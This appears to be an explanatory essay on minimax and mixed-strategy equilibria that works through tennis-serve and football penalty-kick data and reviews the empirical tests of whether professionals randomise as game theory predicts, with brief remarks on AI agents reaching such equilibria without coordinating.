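# Minimax play in professional sport, and whether AI agents reach mixed equilibria without coordinating

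## Mixed strategies, minimax, and what it means to reach them without coordinating

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Predictability is a disadvantage in many of these games. If a tennis player always serves to the same side, or a footballer always shoots penalties into the same corner, opponents soon learn to expect it. The theory's solution is to choose at random, with probabilities calculated from the payoffs. Since 2001 economists have compared this solution with records of professional tennis and football, and several found that players mix their choices almost as the calculation requires. People sometimes cite these findings to argue that capable AI agents in adversarial settings should also reach this solution without agreeing on anything. How far that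 inference holds depends on what the theory predicts, which a single point of tennis can show.

### One point of tennis

The economists Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, treat each point as a separate small game. The server sends the ball to the receiver's left or right. At the same moment the receiver guesses, perhaps only subconsciously, and leans left or right. For each combination, they use a single number, the server's chance of eventually winning the point, which accounts for everything that happens afterwards, including long rallies and second serves. Their example uses hypothetical numbers that resemble those in real matches. "Left" always means the receiver's left.

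| Server's chance of winning | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve to the left | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Serve to the right | 0.73 | 0.49 |

The receiver wins whenever the server does not, so the two players' chances of winning always add up to 1. This makes the game constant-sum, and subtracting one half from every payoff makes it zero-sum without changing either player's incentives.

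Suppose first that each player chooses a pure strategy, meaning a single definite action. If the server always goes left, the receiver should lean left, and the server wins 58% of points. But then the server does better by going right (73%), so the receiver should lean right (49%), so the server should go back to the left (79%), and the cycle repeats. No pair of pure strategies is stable. Against an opponent who predicts every move, the server can secure at most 58% of points, by always serving left, and the receiver can hold the server to 73% at best, by always leaning left. Pure strategies therefore leave a gap between what the two players can guarantee.

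A mixed strategy, which chooses among actions with set probabilities, closes that gap. Let *r* be the probability that the receiver leans left. The server's chances are then:

- serving left: 0.58*r* + 0.79(1 − *r*) = 0.79 − 0.21*r*
- serving right: 0.73*r* + 0.49(1 − *r*) = 0.49 + 0.24*r*

The more often the receiver leans left, the less often the left serve wins and the more often the right serve wins. A clever server will pick the serve with the higher win rate, so the receiver wants that higher rate to be as low as possible. It is lowest when the two rates are equal, which gives 0.30 = 0.45*r*, so *r* = 2/3, and both serves then win 65% of the time.

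The server's problem has the same shape. Let *s* be the probability of serving left. The server's chances are now:

- if the receiver leans left: 0.58*s* + 0.73(1 − *s*) = 0.73 − 0.15*s*
- if the receiver leans right: 0.79*s* + 0.49(1 − *s*) = 0.49 + 0.30*s*

A clever receiver will lean whichever way gives the server the lower chance of winning, so the server wants to make that lower chance as high as possible. The lines cross where 0.24 = 0.45*s*, so *s* = 8/15, or about 53%. The server's chance of winning is again 0.65.

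These are the players' minimax strategies, meaning that each gives its player the best average result that can be guaranteed against any opponent. A server who serves left 8/15 of the time wins 65% of points on average, whatever the receiver does. A receiver who leans left 2/3 of the time limits the server to at most 65% on average. This 65% is called the value of the game.

That the two guarantees meet is a theorem. The mathematician John von Neumann published the proof in 1928, and Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, retraces it. Von Neumann started from the same two guarantees and saw that with pure strategies they need not coincide. He then let each player fix a set of probabilities and draw the action from an urn filled accordingly. With *W*(*s*, *r*) for the server's average chance of winning, the theorem applied to the tennis game is

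max over *s* of min over *r* of *W*(*s*, *r*) = min over *r* of max over *s* of *W*(*s*, *r*) = 0.65,

and an equality of this kind holds in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. Critics have called the solution too defensive, Kjeldsen notes, because it is the best one can do in the worst case. Against a weak opponent a player can often do better by leaving it.

John Nash later extended the idea to any number of players and to games in which interests only partly conflict. A best response is the strategy with the highest payoff against a given strategy of the opponent. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by changing only their own. Nash (1951) points out in *Non-Cooperative Games* that the equilibria of two-player zero-sum games are the pairs of minimax strategies. For a sport such as tennis, "playing minimax"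 and "playing the mixed equilibrium" therefore mean the same thing.

### The opponent's payoffs fix the mix

Oddly, each player's probabilities come from the opponent's payoffs. The receiver found 2/3 by equalising the *server's* chances across the two serves, and the server found 8/15 by making the *receiver* indifferent between the two leans. A player's own preference between left and right matters only because, in a game of pure conflict, one player's payoffs mirror the other's.

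This can lead a player to use a shot less often in equilibrium after improving it, which few coaches would guess. Suppose the server practises the left serve until it wins 85% of points, instead of 79%, when the receiver leans the wrong way. In the new equilibrium, the receiver leans left about 71% of the time, up from 67%, and the server goes left only 47% of the time, down from 53%. The improved serve is still worth having, because the value of the game rises to about 0.66.

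### Two predictions that match records can test

Nobody watching a real match can see the four probabilities or which way the receiver was mentally leaning, so Walker and Wooders could not compute the right mix for a given pair of players and compare it with how those players played. Their records showed where each first serve went and who won the point. The theory makes two predictions about those records.

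One is that every action a player uses in a mixed equilibrium succeeds equally often. By Nash's reasoning, an equilibrium strategy gives positive probability only to actions that do at least as well as any other against the opponent's strategy. If left serves won more often than right serves, the server should stop serving right. If the server uses both in equilibrium, both must therefore win at the same rate, which is 65% here.

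In such a test, the receiver's mix determines whether the server's success rates are equal, so equal rates are evidence that the receiver is mixing correctly but rather little evidence about the server's own mix. With the receiver at 2/3, a server who goes left nine times in ten, well above the equilibrium 8/15, still wins 65% on each side. With the receiver at one half, a server who mixes perfectly at 8/15 wins 68.5% of left serves and 61% of right serves.

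The other prediction is serial independence, meaning that nobody should be able to forecast a player's choice from earlier choices or outcomes. A server who alternates strictly between left and right serves each way half the time, which is close to the ideal proportions. But a receiver who spots the pattern leans the correct way every time, and the server then wins only 53.5% of points, the average of 58% and 49%.

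In theory, independence should hold even though some points in a tennis match matter far more than others. Walker, Wooders and Amir (2010), in *Equilibrium play in matches*, proved that in games of this type a player gains nothing by saving a surprise for the important points. Their result needs a monotonicity condition, in essence that winning a point improves a player's prospects in the match. If that condition holds and each point game has a single equilibrium, the only equilibrium of the whole match is minimax play at every point, regardless of the score. The mix may differ from one point game to another. Walker and Wooders count four point games in a match, because either player may be serving and the point may start from either half of the court, and independence has to hold within each of them.

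### What a mistake costs

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of minimax. Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, define it for a single strategy as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. This is how much an opponent who responds perfectly gains beyond the value of the game.

If the receiver leans left half the time instead of two thirds, the server's best response is to always serve left, which wins 68.5% of points instead of 65%. The receiver's exploitability is 0.035, or 3.5 points in every hundred, for a mix that is wrong by 17 percentage points. The server's errors can lose even fewer points. Serving left at random exactly half the time guarantees the server 64%, one point in a hundred below the game's value of 65%.

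Researchers also use "exploitability" for a pair of strategies, usually averaging over the two players, as in *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026). If the receiver leans left half the time and the server plays the perfect 8/15, the pair's exploitability is half of 0.035, or 0.0175. A pair's exploitability is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. In large games even finding the best response is difficult, and *Approximate exploitability* (2020) covers training an agent to learn one.

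The receiver who leans left half the time also loses nothing unless the server notices and shifts towards the left. A server who sticks to 8/15 still wins exactly 65%, because the minimax mix yields the same result against either lean. If the server shifts entirely to the left, a receiver who notices can reduce the server's win rate to 58%. The pressure to correct a moderately wrong mix is therefore weak, and it comes only from opponents who are observant and willing to take a risk.

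Servers tend to lose more points by following a pattern than by serving to each side in the wrong proportions. A server who always alternates sides gives up 11.5 points in a hundred against a receiver who notices the pattern. One who switches sides after 60% of serves instead of 50% gives up 2.5. That is more than twice the loss from serving left half the time at random, even though the share of left serves is the same.

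### What "without coordinating" means

Here, "without coordinating" means that the players do not communicate and have not agreed on a mix. Nash likewise assumed that each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". In the tennis example, the server can find 8/15 alone from the four numbers in the table, and the receiver can find 2/3 the same way. Neither has to know what the other intends or whether the other will play well. Talking would not help them much, because whatever one side gained from an arrangement, the other would lose, and the loser could always fall back on the minimax guarantee.

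In many other games, there may be several equilibria, and independent players face the further difficulty of ending up in the same one. Nash gives an example in which two players each choose between two actions. Both receive 1 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't. Matching on either action is an equilibrium, but if the players aim for different ones, both lose 10 even though each followed an equilibrium strategy. In a third equilibrium, both toss a coin and lose 4.5 each on average. The players would do much better if they could agree on an action beforehand.

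Two-player zero-sum games never pose this problem, because their equilibria are interchangeable. If one equilibrium pairs strategy A with strategy B, and another pairs C with D, then A with D is an equilibrium too. This is because each equilibrium strategy guarantees its player the value of the game. When any two such strategies meet, the server gets at least the value and the receiver concedes at most the value, so the result is exactly the value and neither player can improve on it. The tennis example has only one equilibrium, but it would have many if the server had two kinds of left serve, flat and sliced, that worked equally well. Any division of the 8/15 between them would be optimal, and the receiver could still lean left 2/3 of the time whichever division the server chose.

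This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect that agents could reach such an equilibrium separately. It does not apply to every adversarial setting. With three players, two may gain by cooperating against the third. If the players' interests overlap even slightly, the equilibria may no longer be interchangeable and may have different payoffs.

Shared experience or training can bring two players' strategies into line without any communication or agreement between them. Two tennis professionals may have had the same coach, or may have met a dozen times and watched hours of each other's matches. Walker and Wooders selected matches between players who knew each other well, so that both would come in with a good sense of the probabilities. Two AI agents may have learned from the same data, or through self-play, in which developers train an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself.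 Someone who sees only the finished play cannot tell which of these influences aligned the strategies. Evidence from well-acquainted professionals is therefore evidence about play without communication, but it is much weaker evidence about play between strangers.

### Three separate questions

"Do they play minimax?" runs together several things that can come apart.

Choosing the right mix requires judgement about probabilities, and an agent that randomises perfectly can still get it wrong. Shachat (2002), in *Mixed Strategy Play and the Minimax Hypothesis*, isolated this choice in the laboratory by eliciting the mixed strategies that subjects meant to play, instead of inferring them from a series of single choices. The intended mixes were not minimax, so poor randomising could not explain all of the subjects' departure from the theory. At equilibrium, every action in the mix also has the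 same expected payoff, so a player has no immediate incentive to keep to the exact proportions. In *Man versus Nash*, Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011) set people against a computer that played its equilibrium mix, and only a minority of the people played theirs.

A player may know that 8/15 is the correct probability and still fail to play unpredictably, because the sequence of choices has a pattern in it. People who try to be random usually switch too often, and Walker and Wooders found a weaker form of the same habit among top tennis players. A computer program that can call a random number generator avoids this problem, but an agent that must produce randomness through its own decisions may struggle with it.

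The tennis players and most AI agents adjust to experience rather than solve equations. Their adjustments may lead them to the equilibrium, around it or away from it. In fictitious play, one of the oldest models of such learning, each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the opponent's average behaviour so far. Cloud and colleagues recount Julia Robinson's 1951 proof that in two-player zero-sum games the players' *average* strategies converge to an equilibrium. But in any given round each player typically uses a pure strategy, which an opponent who knew the learning rule and the history could predict.

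## Tennis serves tested point by point

Match records can help answer two of these three questions: whether players mix in the right proportions, and whether their choices form a pattern. Walker and Wooders were the first to test both on professional athletes. They used videotapes of ten men's matches, eight of them finals, played at Grand Slam tournaments and the year-end Masters between 1974 and 1997. They classified each point by the direction of the first serve, even when that serve was a fault. They excluded the 6% of first serves that went to the centre, and did not analyse second serves separately because there were too few. This left 3,026 first serves divided among 40 point games, about 75 in each.

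Over the whole sample, servers won 64% of points on serves to the left and 65% on serves to the right. These similar totals are weak evidence of minimax play, because an advantage on the left in some point games could cancel an advantage on the right in others. The theory applies to each point game, so Walker and Wooders tested each one separately.

### Forty pairs of win rates

Their basic tool was Pearson's chi-square test, which is easiest to follow on a single point game. In the 1995 US Open final, Pete Sampras served to Andre Agassi 59 times from the deuce court, the server's right-hand half, not counting serves to the centre. He won 61% of the points when he served left and 85% when he served right, or 42 of the 59 points (71%) overall. The test compares the numbers of points won and lost on each side with the numbers expected if both serves had been equally good, which here means a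 71% win rate on each.

| Sampras to Agassi, deuce court | Left serves | Right serves |
|---|---|---|
| Points won | 20 (23.5) | 22 (18.5) |
| Points lost | 13 (9.5) | 4 (7.5) |

For each cell, the test squares the difference between the actual and expected counts and divides by the expected count. The four results add up to 4.087. If the two serves were equally likely to win the point, a total at least this large would occur about 4.3% of the time (p = 0.043), so the test rejects equal win rates at the usual 5% level.

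This was the only one of the 40 point games in which the test rejected the theory. Forty tests at the 5% level should produce about two rejections even if the theory is exactly right, so one rejection is not evidence against it.

Individual tests could miss small differences in win rates that are detectable together, so Walker and Wooders summed the 40 test statistics. If win rates are equal in all 40 cases, the sum averages 40 and exceeds 55.75 only 5% of the time. The actual sum was 30.801, with a p-value of 0.852.

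They also used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares a set of numbers with an expected distribution. When a hypothesis is true, its p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth of them below 0.1 and half below 0.5. The largest gap between the 40 actual p-values and this even spread was about 0.11, and chance produces a gap at least that large 76% of the time. The same tests firmly reject equal win rates in the data from Barry O'Neill's card-game experiment with students.

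### The receiver's part, and what the tests could miss

Nobody recorded which way the receivers leaned, but the 40 pairs of win rates are an indirect test of it, because whether the two rates in a pair are equal depends on how often the receiver leans each way.

Walker and Wooders used this link to calculate the statistical power of their joint test, meaning how often it would detect receivers who used the wrong mix. They simulated 40 point games with the payoffs from the earlier example, in which the receiver should lean left two thirds of the time. If every receiver leans left only half the time, the test rejects minimax play with probability 0.58. If receivers lean left 40% of the time, left serves win 70.6% of points and right serves 58.6%, and the probability of rejection rises to 0.98.

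Smaller errors mostly go undetected. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) calculated in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* that if receivers lean left 60% of the time, the joint test rejects with probability 0.085, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. The ten matches are therefore evidence against large errors by receivers, but moderate ones remain possible. A server who always served left would gain only 1.4 points in a hundred from such an error.

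*Minimax Under Pressure* (2025), a critical re-examination of this literature, points out that the two win rates differ by five percentage points or more in 29 of the 40 point games. With 75 serves split about evenly, chance alone would produce such a gap in roughly two games out of three if the true win rates were equal. Moderately unequal win rates would produce similar gaps in samples this small.

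Walker and Wooders chose long matches to get enough serves, but they also acknowledged that a match may run long partly because both players play as the equilibrium predicts.

### Women, juniors and a line drawn differently

Hsu, Huang and Tang (2007) repeated the test in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon: Comment*, using ten men's, nine women's and eight juniors' matches. The joint test gave p-values of 0.716 for the women, 0.551 for the juniors and 0.067 for the men. Taken at face value, the women's matches fit best and the men's worst.

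The amount of data explains much of this. The men's point games averaged 62 serves, the women's 39 and the juniors' 23. In one junior point game with only 20 serves, the server won 33% of left serves and 75% of right serves, yet the test did not reject equal win rates at the 5% level. Failing to reject with so few serves is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

Three matches appear in both studies, including the Sampras–Agassi final, and the counts differ. From the same deuce court, Hsu, Huang and Tang counted 30 left serves by Sampras, with 20 points won, and 28 right serves, with 24 won. These counts give a p-value of 0.090, so the original study's only rejection at the 5% level disappears. They suspect they drew the line between left and right slightly differently from the original study.

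The three economists had been more doubtful in an earlier working paper, for reasons that do not appear in the published comment. Tang, Hsu and Huang (2004), in *Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon?*, called the support for minimax "mixed", although their data passed all of Walker and Wooders's tests. They argued that the test of equal win rates may lack power, and that a serve may depend on earlier serves, on how well those serves did, or on how long the match has lasted. They reported that simple rules that need little information outperformed the minimax hypothesis for a significant number of top players, and that juniors tended to use simpler rules than adults.

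### Nearly half a million serves

To increase statistical power, Gauriot and colleagues used a larger dataset. They obtained official records from Hawk-Eye, the ball-tracking system that tournaments use to settle disputed line calls, for 3,172 professional singles matches between March 2005 and March 2009. They discarded any game in which the recorded score made no sense at some point, and kept 465,262 first and second serves. They included every match with Hawk-Eye running, which avoided the bias that might come from choosing long matches. However, Hawk-Eye was mostly on the main courts, where the best players appear.

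Hawk-Eye also measures where the ball bounces instead of relying on a coder's judgement, but it cannot record where the server was aiming. Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, asked eight college players to mark their ideal targets on the court with tape and then serve at them. In 57 of 64 combinations of player, target area and first or second serve, the target was closer to the lines than the centre of where the serves landed. This difference matters less when a study only separates left from right, because most serves go far to one side or the other.

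The older tests can reject equilibrium play even when it is present if they are applied to thousands of point games. A point game with 30 serves has a limited number of possible outcomes, so its Pearson p-value can take only certain values, and these are not spread quite evenly between 0 and 1. This unevenness is too small to notice with 40 point games, but with 7,000 the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects it and wrongly rejects the theory. When Gauriot and colleagues simulated 7,000 point games with perfect equilibrium play, this test rejected equilibrium every time, and the test based on summing the Pearson statistics rejected it 65% of the time.

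Their replacement starts from Fisher's exact test. Imagine writing the results of Sampras's 59 points on cards, 42 wins and 17 losses, then shuffling them and dealing 33 to the left serves and 26 to the right. If the two serves are equally good, the actual results are just one such deal. The probability that exactly *k* of the wins land on the left is

C(33, *k*) × C(26, 42 − *k*) / C(59, 42),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*. Sampras's true chance of winning a point, which nobody knows, has dropped out of the calculation.

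By this formula, the probability of 19 or fewer wins on the left is 0.009, and of 20 or fewer it is 0.040. Sampras had 20, so the new test draws a number at random between 0.009 and 0.040. Each possible result has its own interval between 0 and 1, whose length equals the probability of that result. If win rates are equal, the number drawn is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however few serves there are. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can then check whether thousands of these numbers, taken together, are evenly spread.

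The drawback is that the test's result depends partly on chance. For Sampras's point game alone, the test would reject equal win rates at the 5% level if the number fell below 0.025, which happens about half the time. Gauriot and colleagues therefore ran the whole procedure 10,000 times on the same data and reported how often it rejected equal win rates.

| Group | Point games | Serves | Runs that reject at the 5% level |
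|---|---|---|---|
| Men, first serves | 7,198 | 226,298 | 0.01% |
| Men, second serves | 7,198 | 86,702 | 2.58% |
| Women, first serves | 4,108 | 110,886 | 44.73% |
| Women, second serves | 4,108 | 41,376 | 16.01% |

The men's result is strong evidence because the test can detect small departures from minimax play. In simulations with 7,000 point games, it rejected minimax play with probability 0.85 when all receivers leaned left 65% of the time instead of 66.7%. The new test also upheld the earlier findings for men in both small samples. On Hsu, Huang and Tang's data, however, it rejected minimax play in 18% of runs for women and 49% for juniors.

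For women's first serves, the test rejects the theory in 44.73% of runs on the same serves, with only the random draws changing. A researcher who ran the test once would therefore have had a nearly even chance of rejecting the theory, but this is not the probability that the theory is false.

Gauriot and colleagues also estimated how far from equilibrium the women would have to be to produce this figure. In the example game, receivers would produce it by leaning left 65.3% or 67.7% of the time instead of 66.7%. Against the 65.3% receiver, a server who always went left would win 65.28% of points instead of 65%. In a three-set match between otherwise equal players, that would raise the player's chance of winning from 50% to about 51.4%. Even this overstates the benefit, because it assumes the server spots the error at once and the receiver never reacts. But the simulation gives every receiver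 the same error, and real players could vary more widely around the equilibrium mix.

### Do better players come closer?

Because the receiver's mix equalises the win rates, Gauriot and colleagues split the first serves at the receivers' median ranking, which was 22nd in the world for men and 17th for women. Male receivers in both halves passed the test. Female receivers in the upper half passed comfortably, but those in the lower half failed decisively.

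They suggest that being a poor receiver is a greater disadvantage in men's tennis. Men win 64% of points on their own serve and women 58%, and 8.7% of men's first serves are aces, about twice the women's rate. A man who is easy to exploit on return may never reach the show courts, whereas a woman can make up for it later in the rally. If so, the close fit among men comes partly from selection, in which players with the wrong mix are eliminated. The ranking data cannot distinguish this from individual players learning the right mix.

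The finding about lower-ranked women also depends on the choice of test. Gauriot and colleagues ran a second test, whose final result involves no random draw, and it did not reject equal win rates for these receivers (p = 0.766). For women as a whole, it rejected equal win rates on second serves but not on first serves, the reverse of what the main test suggests. They attribute this to the second test's much lower power, which their simulations support. Still, the evidence that ranking matters for women's returns is weaker than the evidence that men's win rates are equal.

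### Switching sides too often

The order of the serves gives much weaker support for equilibrium. Walker and Wooders used a runs test, where a run is an unbroken string of serves to the same side. The sequence left, left, right, left has three runs. The test checks whether a server changes sides more or less often than would be expected if the order were random.

In the 1987 Australian Open final, Stefan Edberg's serves to Pat Cash from the ad court (the left-hand half) formed 40 runs, or unbroken sequences of serves in the same direction. A random ordering of the same serves would average about 31. Sampras's 59 serves to Agassi had too few runs, 22 where about 30 would be normal, although Hsu, Huang and Tang's coding of the same game gave an unremarkable 28. The test rejected serial independence in five of the 40 point games, three times for too many runs and twice for too few. Taken together,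 the 40 games had too many runs (p = 0.001).

Hsu, Huang and Tang could not reject independence for men, women or juniors. Larger samples later settled the disagreement. *Randomization and serial dependence in professional tennis matches* (Spiliopoulos, 2018) analysed 143,743 serves by 391 men, from a database that volunteers compile by watching matches. Independence failed in 12% of the 4,372 point games, usually because the server switched too often. Spiliopoulos calculated that two studies as small as the earlier ones had roughly a 50% chance of reaching opposite conclusions even if both sampled the same behaviour.

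The Hawk-Eye data led to the same rejection, with p-values of practically zero for both sexes. By Gauriot and colleagues' estimates, a man who serves equally often to each side follows a right serve with another right serve only 42% of the time, and a woman who does so, only 34%.

With the payoffs of the earlier example, a receiver who used these habits to anticipate the next serve would win about 2.1 more points in a hundred against the man and about 3.8 more against the woman. Both gains are far larger than the 0.28 points that women would lose through their receiving error. Professionals thus seem better at mixing their choices in the right proportions than at making the order unpredictable. Over-switching can persist because a receiver who keeps to the minimax mix does not exploit it.

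Ranking matters here too, but the two large studies describe its effect differently. Gauriot and colleagues found that higher-ranked men come closer to independence, because their serves are less predictable from the previous one, while ranking makes no difference among women. In Spiliopoulos's data, the departure from independence shrinks as men's rankings improve, then reverses at the very top. His fitted line predicts about 10% more runs than independence implies for a player whose best ranking was 500th, 2% more for one who reached 10th, and 3% fewer for a world number one.

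The individual records are more uneven than the line. Roger Federer had 10.7% fewer runs than a random server would, Novak Djokovic 13.4% fewer and Andy Murray 3.4% fewer, while Rafael Nadal had 6.9% more. All four failed the test of independence. Federer's shortfall amounts to three or four runs in a match, which an opponent would struggle to notice during play.

Spiliopoulos suggests that switching sides too little could be a response to receivers who expect a switch. If so, the best servers would be deliberately leaving the equilibrium to profit from receivers' mistakes. He could not test this because the records do not show which way receivers lean. He also checked whether players adjust to their opponent's ranking and found no systematic sign that they do.

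Zhu and Naikar (2026), in *Predicting Tennis Serve Directions with Machine Learning*, trained separate models for leading players to predict whether the first serve would go wide, at the body or down the middle. The models were right about 49% of the time for men and 44% for women, well above the one third expected from random guessing. But Zhu and Naikar do not compare these results with always guessing the player's favourite direction. If a server randomises perfectly but goes down the middle half the time, always guessing the middle will be right 50% of the time. The accuracy figures therefore cannot show whether there is any pattern in the order of the serves.

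### Big points and a third direction

The win-rate tests described so far all pool the points of a match regardless of the score, and they either leave out serves at the receiver's body or count them as left or right. *Minimax Under Pressure* counts body serves as a separate direction and splits ordinary points from "pressure" points such as 30–30, deuce, break points and tie-breaks. It covers the ten men who hit the most aces per match in 2010–2015. If servers followed minimax at every point, with the same payoffs throughout, they should win equally often with each direction within both groups of points, and their mix of directions should be the same in both.

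A joint test of these two predictions rejects them at the 1% level. Tests of individual players reject them for six of the ten at the 5% level. When points are not divided by pressure, the combined tests no longer reject even at the 5% level. Under pressure, most of the servers chose their more successful directions more often and almost stopped hitting body serves. On ordinary points from the ad court, for instance, John Isner served down the middle 56% of the time and wide 38%, although the wide serve won more often (72% against 65%). On pressure points he went wide more often.

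The study had to combine matches against different opponents to get enough pressure points. It included only hard-court matches against right-handers with two-handed backhands and similar rankings, but it still assumes that the same mix of serves is optimal against all of them. Walker and Wooders did not need this assumption because they compared serves only within a match.

A server who changes the mix under pressure may still be playing optimally. Walker, Wooders and Amir prove that the score should not affect the mix as long as the payoffs of each point game stay the same. But a receiver may get better at returning a serve after seeing it many times. Isner might then be right to save the wide serve for break points, and the mistake would be to treat each point as a separate game. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) test whole service games instead and also reject equilibrium.

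## Penalty kicks in football

None of the tennis records include the receiver's guess. In football, film of a penalty kick shows the goalkeeper's dive as clearly as the direction of the shot, so researchers can test both players' choices.

A penalty is also closer than a serve to a single simultaneous move in game theory. The ball travels the 11 metres to the goal line in about 0.3 seconds, less time than a goalkeeper needs to react and cover the distance, so the goalkeeper has to commit at about the moment of the kick. No other player may interfere, and the result is known at once. In tennis, a long rally may follow the serve, and its outcome depends on many further choices.

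*Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) used these features to test the theory on 1,417 penalties from professional matches between 1995 and 2000, mostly in Spain, Italy and England. The tests on individuals covered the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who were each involved in at least 30 penalties.

### Solving the penalty game

Most kickers have a strong side. Players usually strike a penalty with the inside of the foot, so a right-footed kicker finds it easier to shoot to the goalkeeper's right, and a left-footed kicker to the goalkeeper's left. Palacios-Huerta relabelled every kick and dive as going to the kicker's strong or weak side, after checking that the game was otherwise the same for both kinds of kicker. He counted shots down the middle as strong-side shots, because professionals told him that they found the two equally natural. The chances of a goal in his sample were:

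| | Goalkeeper dives to the weak side | Goalkeeper dives to the strong side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the weak side | 58.30% | 94.97% |
| Kick to the strong side | 92.91% | 69.92% |

The solution follows the same steps as the tennis example. Let *g* be the probability that the goalkeeper dives to the weak side. The kicker's chances of scoring, in per cent, are then:

- shooting to the weak side: 94.97 − 36.67*g*
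- shooting to the strong side: 69.92 + 22.99*g*

These are equal when 25.05 = 59.66*g*, so *g* = 0.4199. Let *k* be the probability that the kicker shoots to the weak side. The chance of a goal is 92.91 − 34.61*k* if the goalkeeper dives to the weak side and 69.92 + 25.05*k* if the goalkeeper dives to the strong side. These are equal when 22.99 = 59.66*k*, so *k* = 0.3854. The value of the game is a 79.6% chance of a goal.

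| Share of choices to the weak side | Equilibrium | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Kickers | 38.54% | 39.98% |
| Goalkeepers | 41.99% | 42.31% |

The remaining errors change the scoring rate very little. A goalkeeper who exploited the kickers' actual mix by always diving to the weak side would concede 79.1% of penalties instead of 79.6%. A kicker who exploited the goalkeepers' actual mix would gain less than a tenth of a goal per hundred kicks.

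The match is striking, but it is between averages. If 39% of kickers always shot to their weak side and the rest always shot to their strong side, the average would fit the theory even though every kicker would be completely predictable. The real kickers did mix, with weak-side shares ranging from 19% to 55%. This spread is not evidence against the theory, because the right mix depends on each player's abilities, but it means that the theory has to be tested player by player.

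### Forty-two players, one at a time

When goalkeepers mix correctly, kickers have the same success rate with each of their choices, and the same holds for goalkeepers when kickers mix correctly. Walker and Wooders could test only one of these relationships, but Palacios-Huerta could test both. He used the same chi-square test, counting any penalty that did not produce a goal as a success for the goalkeeper.

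Zinedine Zidane took 40 penalties and scored 74% of those to his weak side and 76% of those to his strong side. Penev of Atlético Madrid scored all 16 of his weak-side penalties but 18 of 24 on his strong side, and the test rejected equal success for him (p = 0.030). He was one of three players out of 42 for whom it did so at the 5% level, where chance would produce about two. The joint test did not reject equal success for all players together (p = 0.389), for the kickers (p = 0.340) or for the goalkeepers (p = 0.470).

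Pressure did not change the results much. In the last ten minutes of matches the scoring rate was 73%, compared with 80% overall, because kickers missed the goal or hit the frame more often, not because goalkeepers made more saves. When Palacios-Huerta removed late penalties in close matches, the test rejected equal success rates for two players instead of three.

The strength of this evidence depends on the power of the tests. Palacios-Huerta reports from simulations that if goalkeepers had dived equally often to each side, the joint test for kickers would have rejected equal success with probability 0.70. If kickers had split their shots equally, the test for goalkeepers would have rejected it with probability 0.92. Both figures look far too high for the sample size. His scoring table implies that kickers facing a goalkeeper who splits dives equally would score 76.6% on the weak side and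 81.4% on the strong side. A gap of 4.8 points is hard to detect with about 37 kicks per player, even across 22 players.

Assuming that every player faces the average scoring table, a standard approximation for chi-square tests gives a power of about 0.11 for the kickers' test and 0.20 for the goalkeepers'. The same approximation gives 0.57 for Walker and Wooders's tennis test, almost exactly the 0.58 they found by simulation. It also suggests that goalkeepers would have to dive to the strong side about 80% of the time, instead of the equilibrium 58%, for the kickers' test to detect the error in three samples out of four. The equal success rates of these 42 players are therefore evidence against large errors, but only weak evidence against smaller ones.

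### Penalties in sequence

The evidence on serial independence is stronger. Palacios-Huerta put each player's penalties in date order and counted runs, as Walker and Wooders had done for serves. The test rejected independence at the 5% level for two of the 42 players, again about the number expected by chance. A joint test gave an average p-value of 0.780.

If a footballer over-switched as much as male tennis professionals do, a typical sequence of 37 penalties would contain two or three extra runs. That is too few to notice in one player, but the joint test would very probably detect the habit if all 42 players had it.

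Palacios-Huerta also tested whether each player's choice depended on the two previous penalties, including the opponents' choices and whether the player's own choices had matched them. A goalkeeper prone to the gambler's fallacy, who expects a shot to the left because the last two went right, should fail this test. No player failed it at the 5% level. The same regressions included the opponent's choice on the current kick, to see whether one player was reading the other. Eight of the 42 players showed a connection at the 20% level, where chance alone would produce eight or nine. Palacios-Huerta took the result as a possible hint that some players can "read the opponent's face".

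Footballers may find it easier than tennis players to make each choice independently of earlier ones, because they have more time to forget those choices. Most players in the sample faced no more than 15 or 20 penalties in a season, while a tennis player may serve dozens of times in an hour. Palacios-Huerta reports that choices were also independent in penalty shootouts, the series of kicks that decides a drawn knockout match. But a different player must take each of a team's first five kicks, so shootouts mainly test whether goalkeepers can choose independently in quick succession.

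### When different opponents share a sample

Even a frequent penalty taker seldom meets the same goalkeeper more than a few times. Palacios-Huerta therefore had to combine kicks against many goalkeepers to get 30 or 40 observations of one kicker. Walker and Wooders avoided this problem by comparing tennis serves within a single match.

In *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous*, Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose (2002) analysed 459 penalties, treating left, centre and right as separate actions. Most players appeared in five penalties or fewer, so they could not test individuals. Instead, they worked out what the theory predicts for a pool of different players. They found that success rates can be equal across actions for every pairing of kicker and goalkeeper but unequal when the pairings are combined.

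*Strategic Behavior in Risky Competitive Settings* (Sentana, 2021) gives the example of a kicker who faces two goalkeepers. When they guess the right side, goalkeeper A saves almost every shot and goalkeeper B saves far fewer. The kicker plays the equilibrium mix against each goalkeeper, and each goalkeeper does the same against the kicker.

| | Share of kicks to the left | Left kicks scored | Right kicks scored |
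|---|---|---|---|
| Against A (20% of kicks) | 51% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Against B (80% of kicks) | 13% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Both together | 21% | 70% | 85% |

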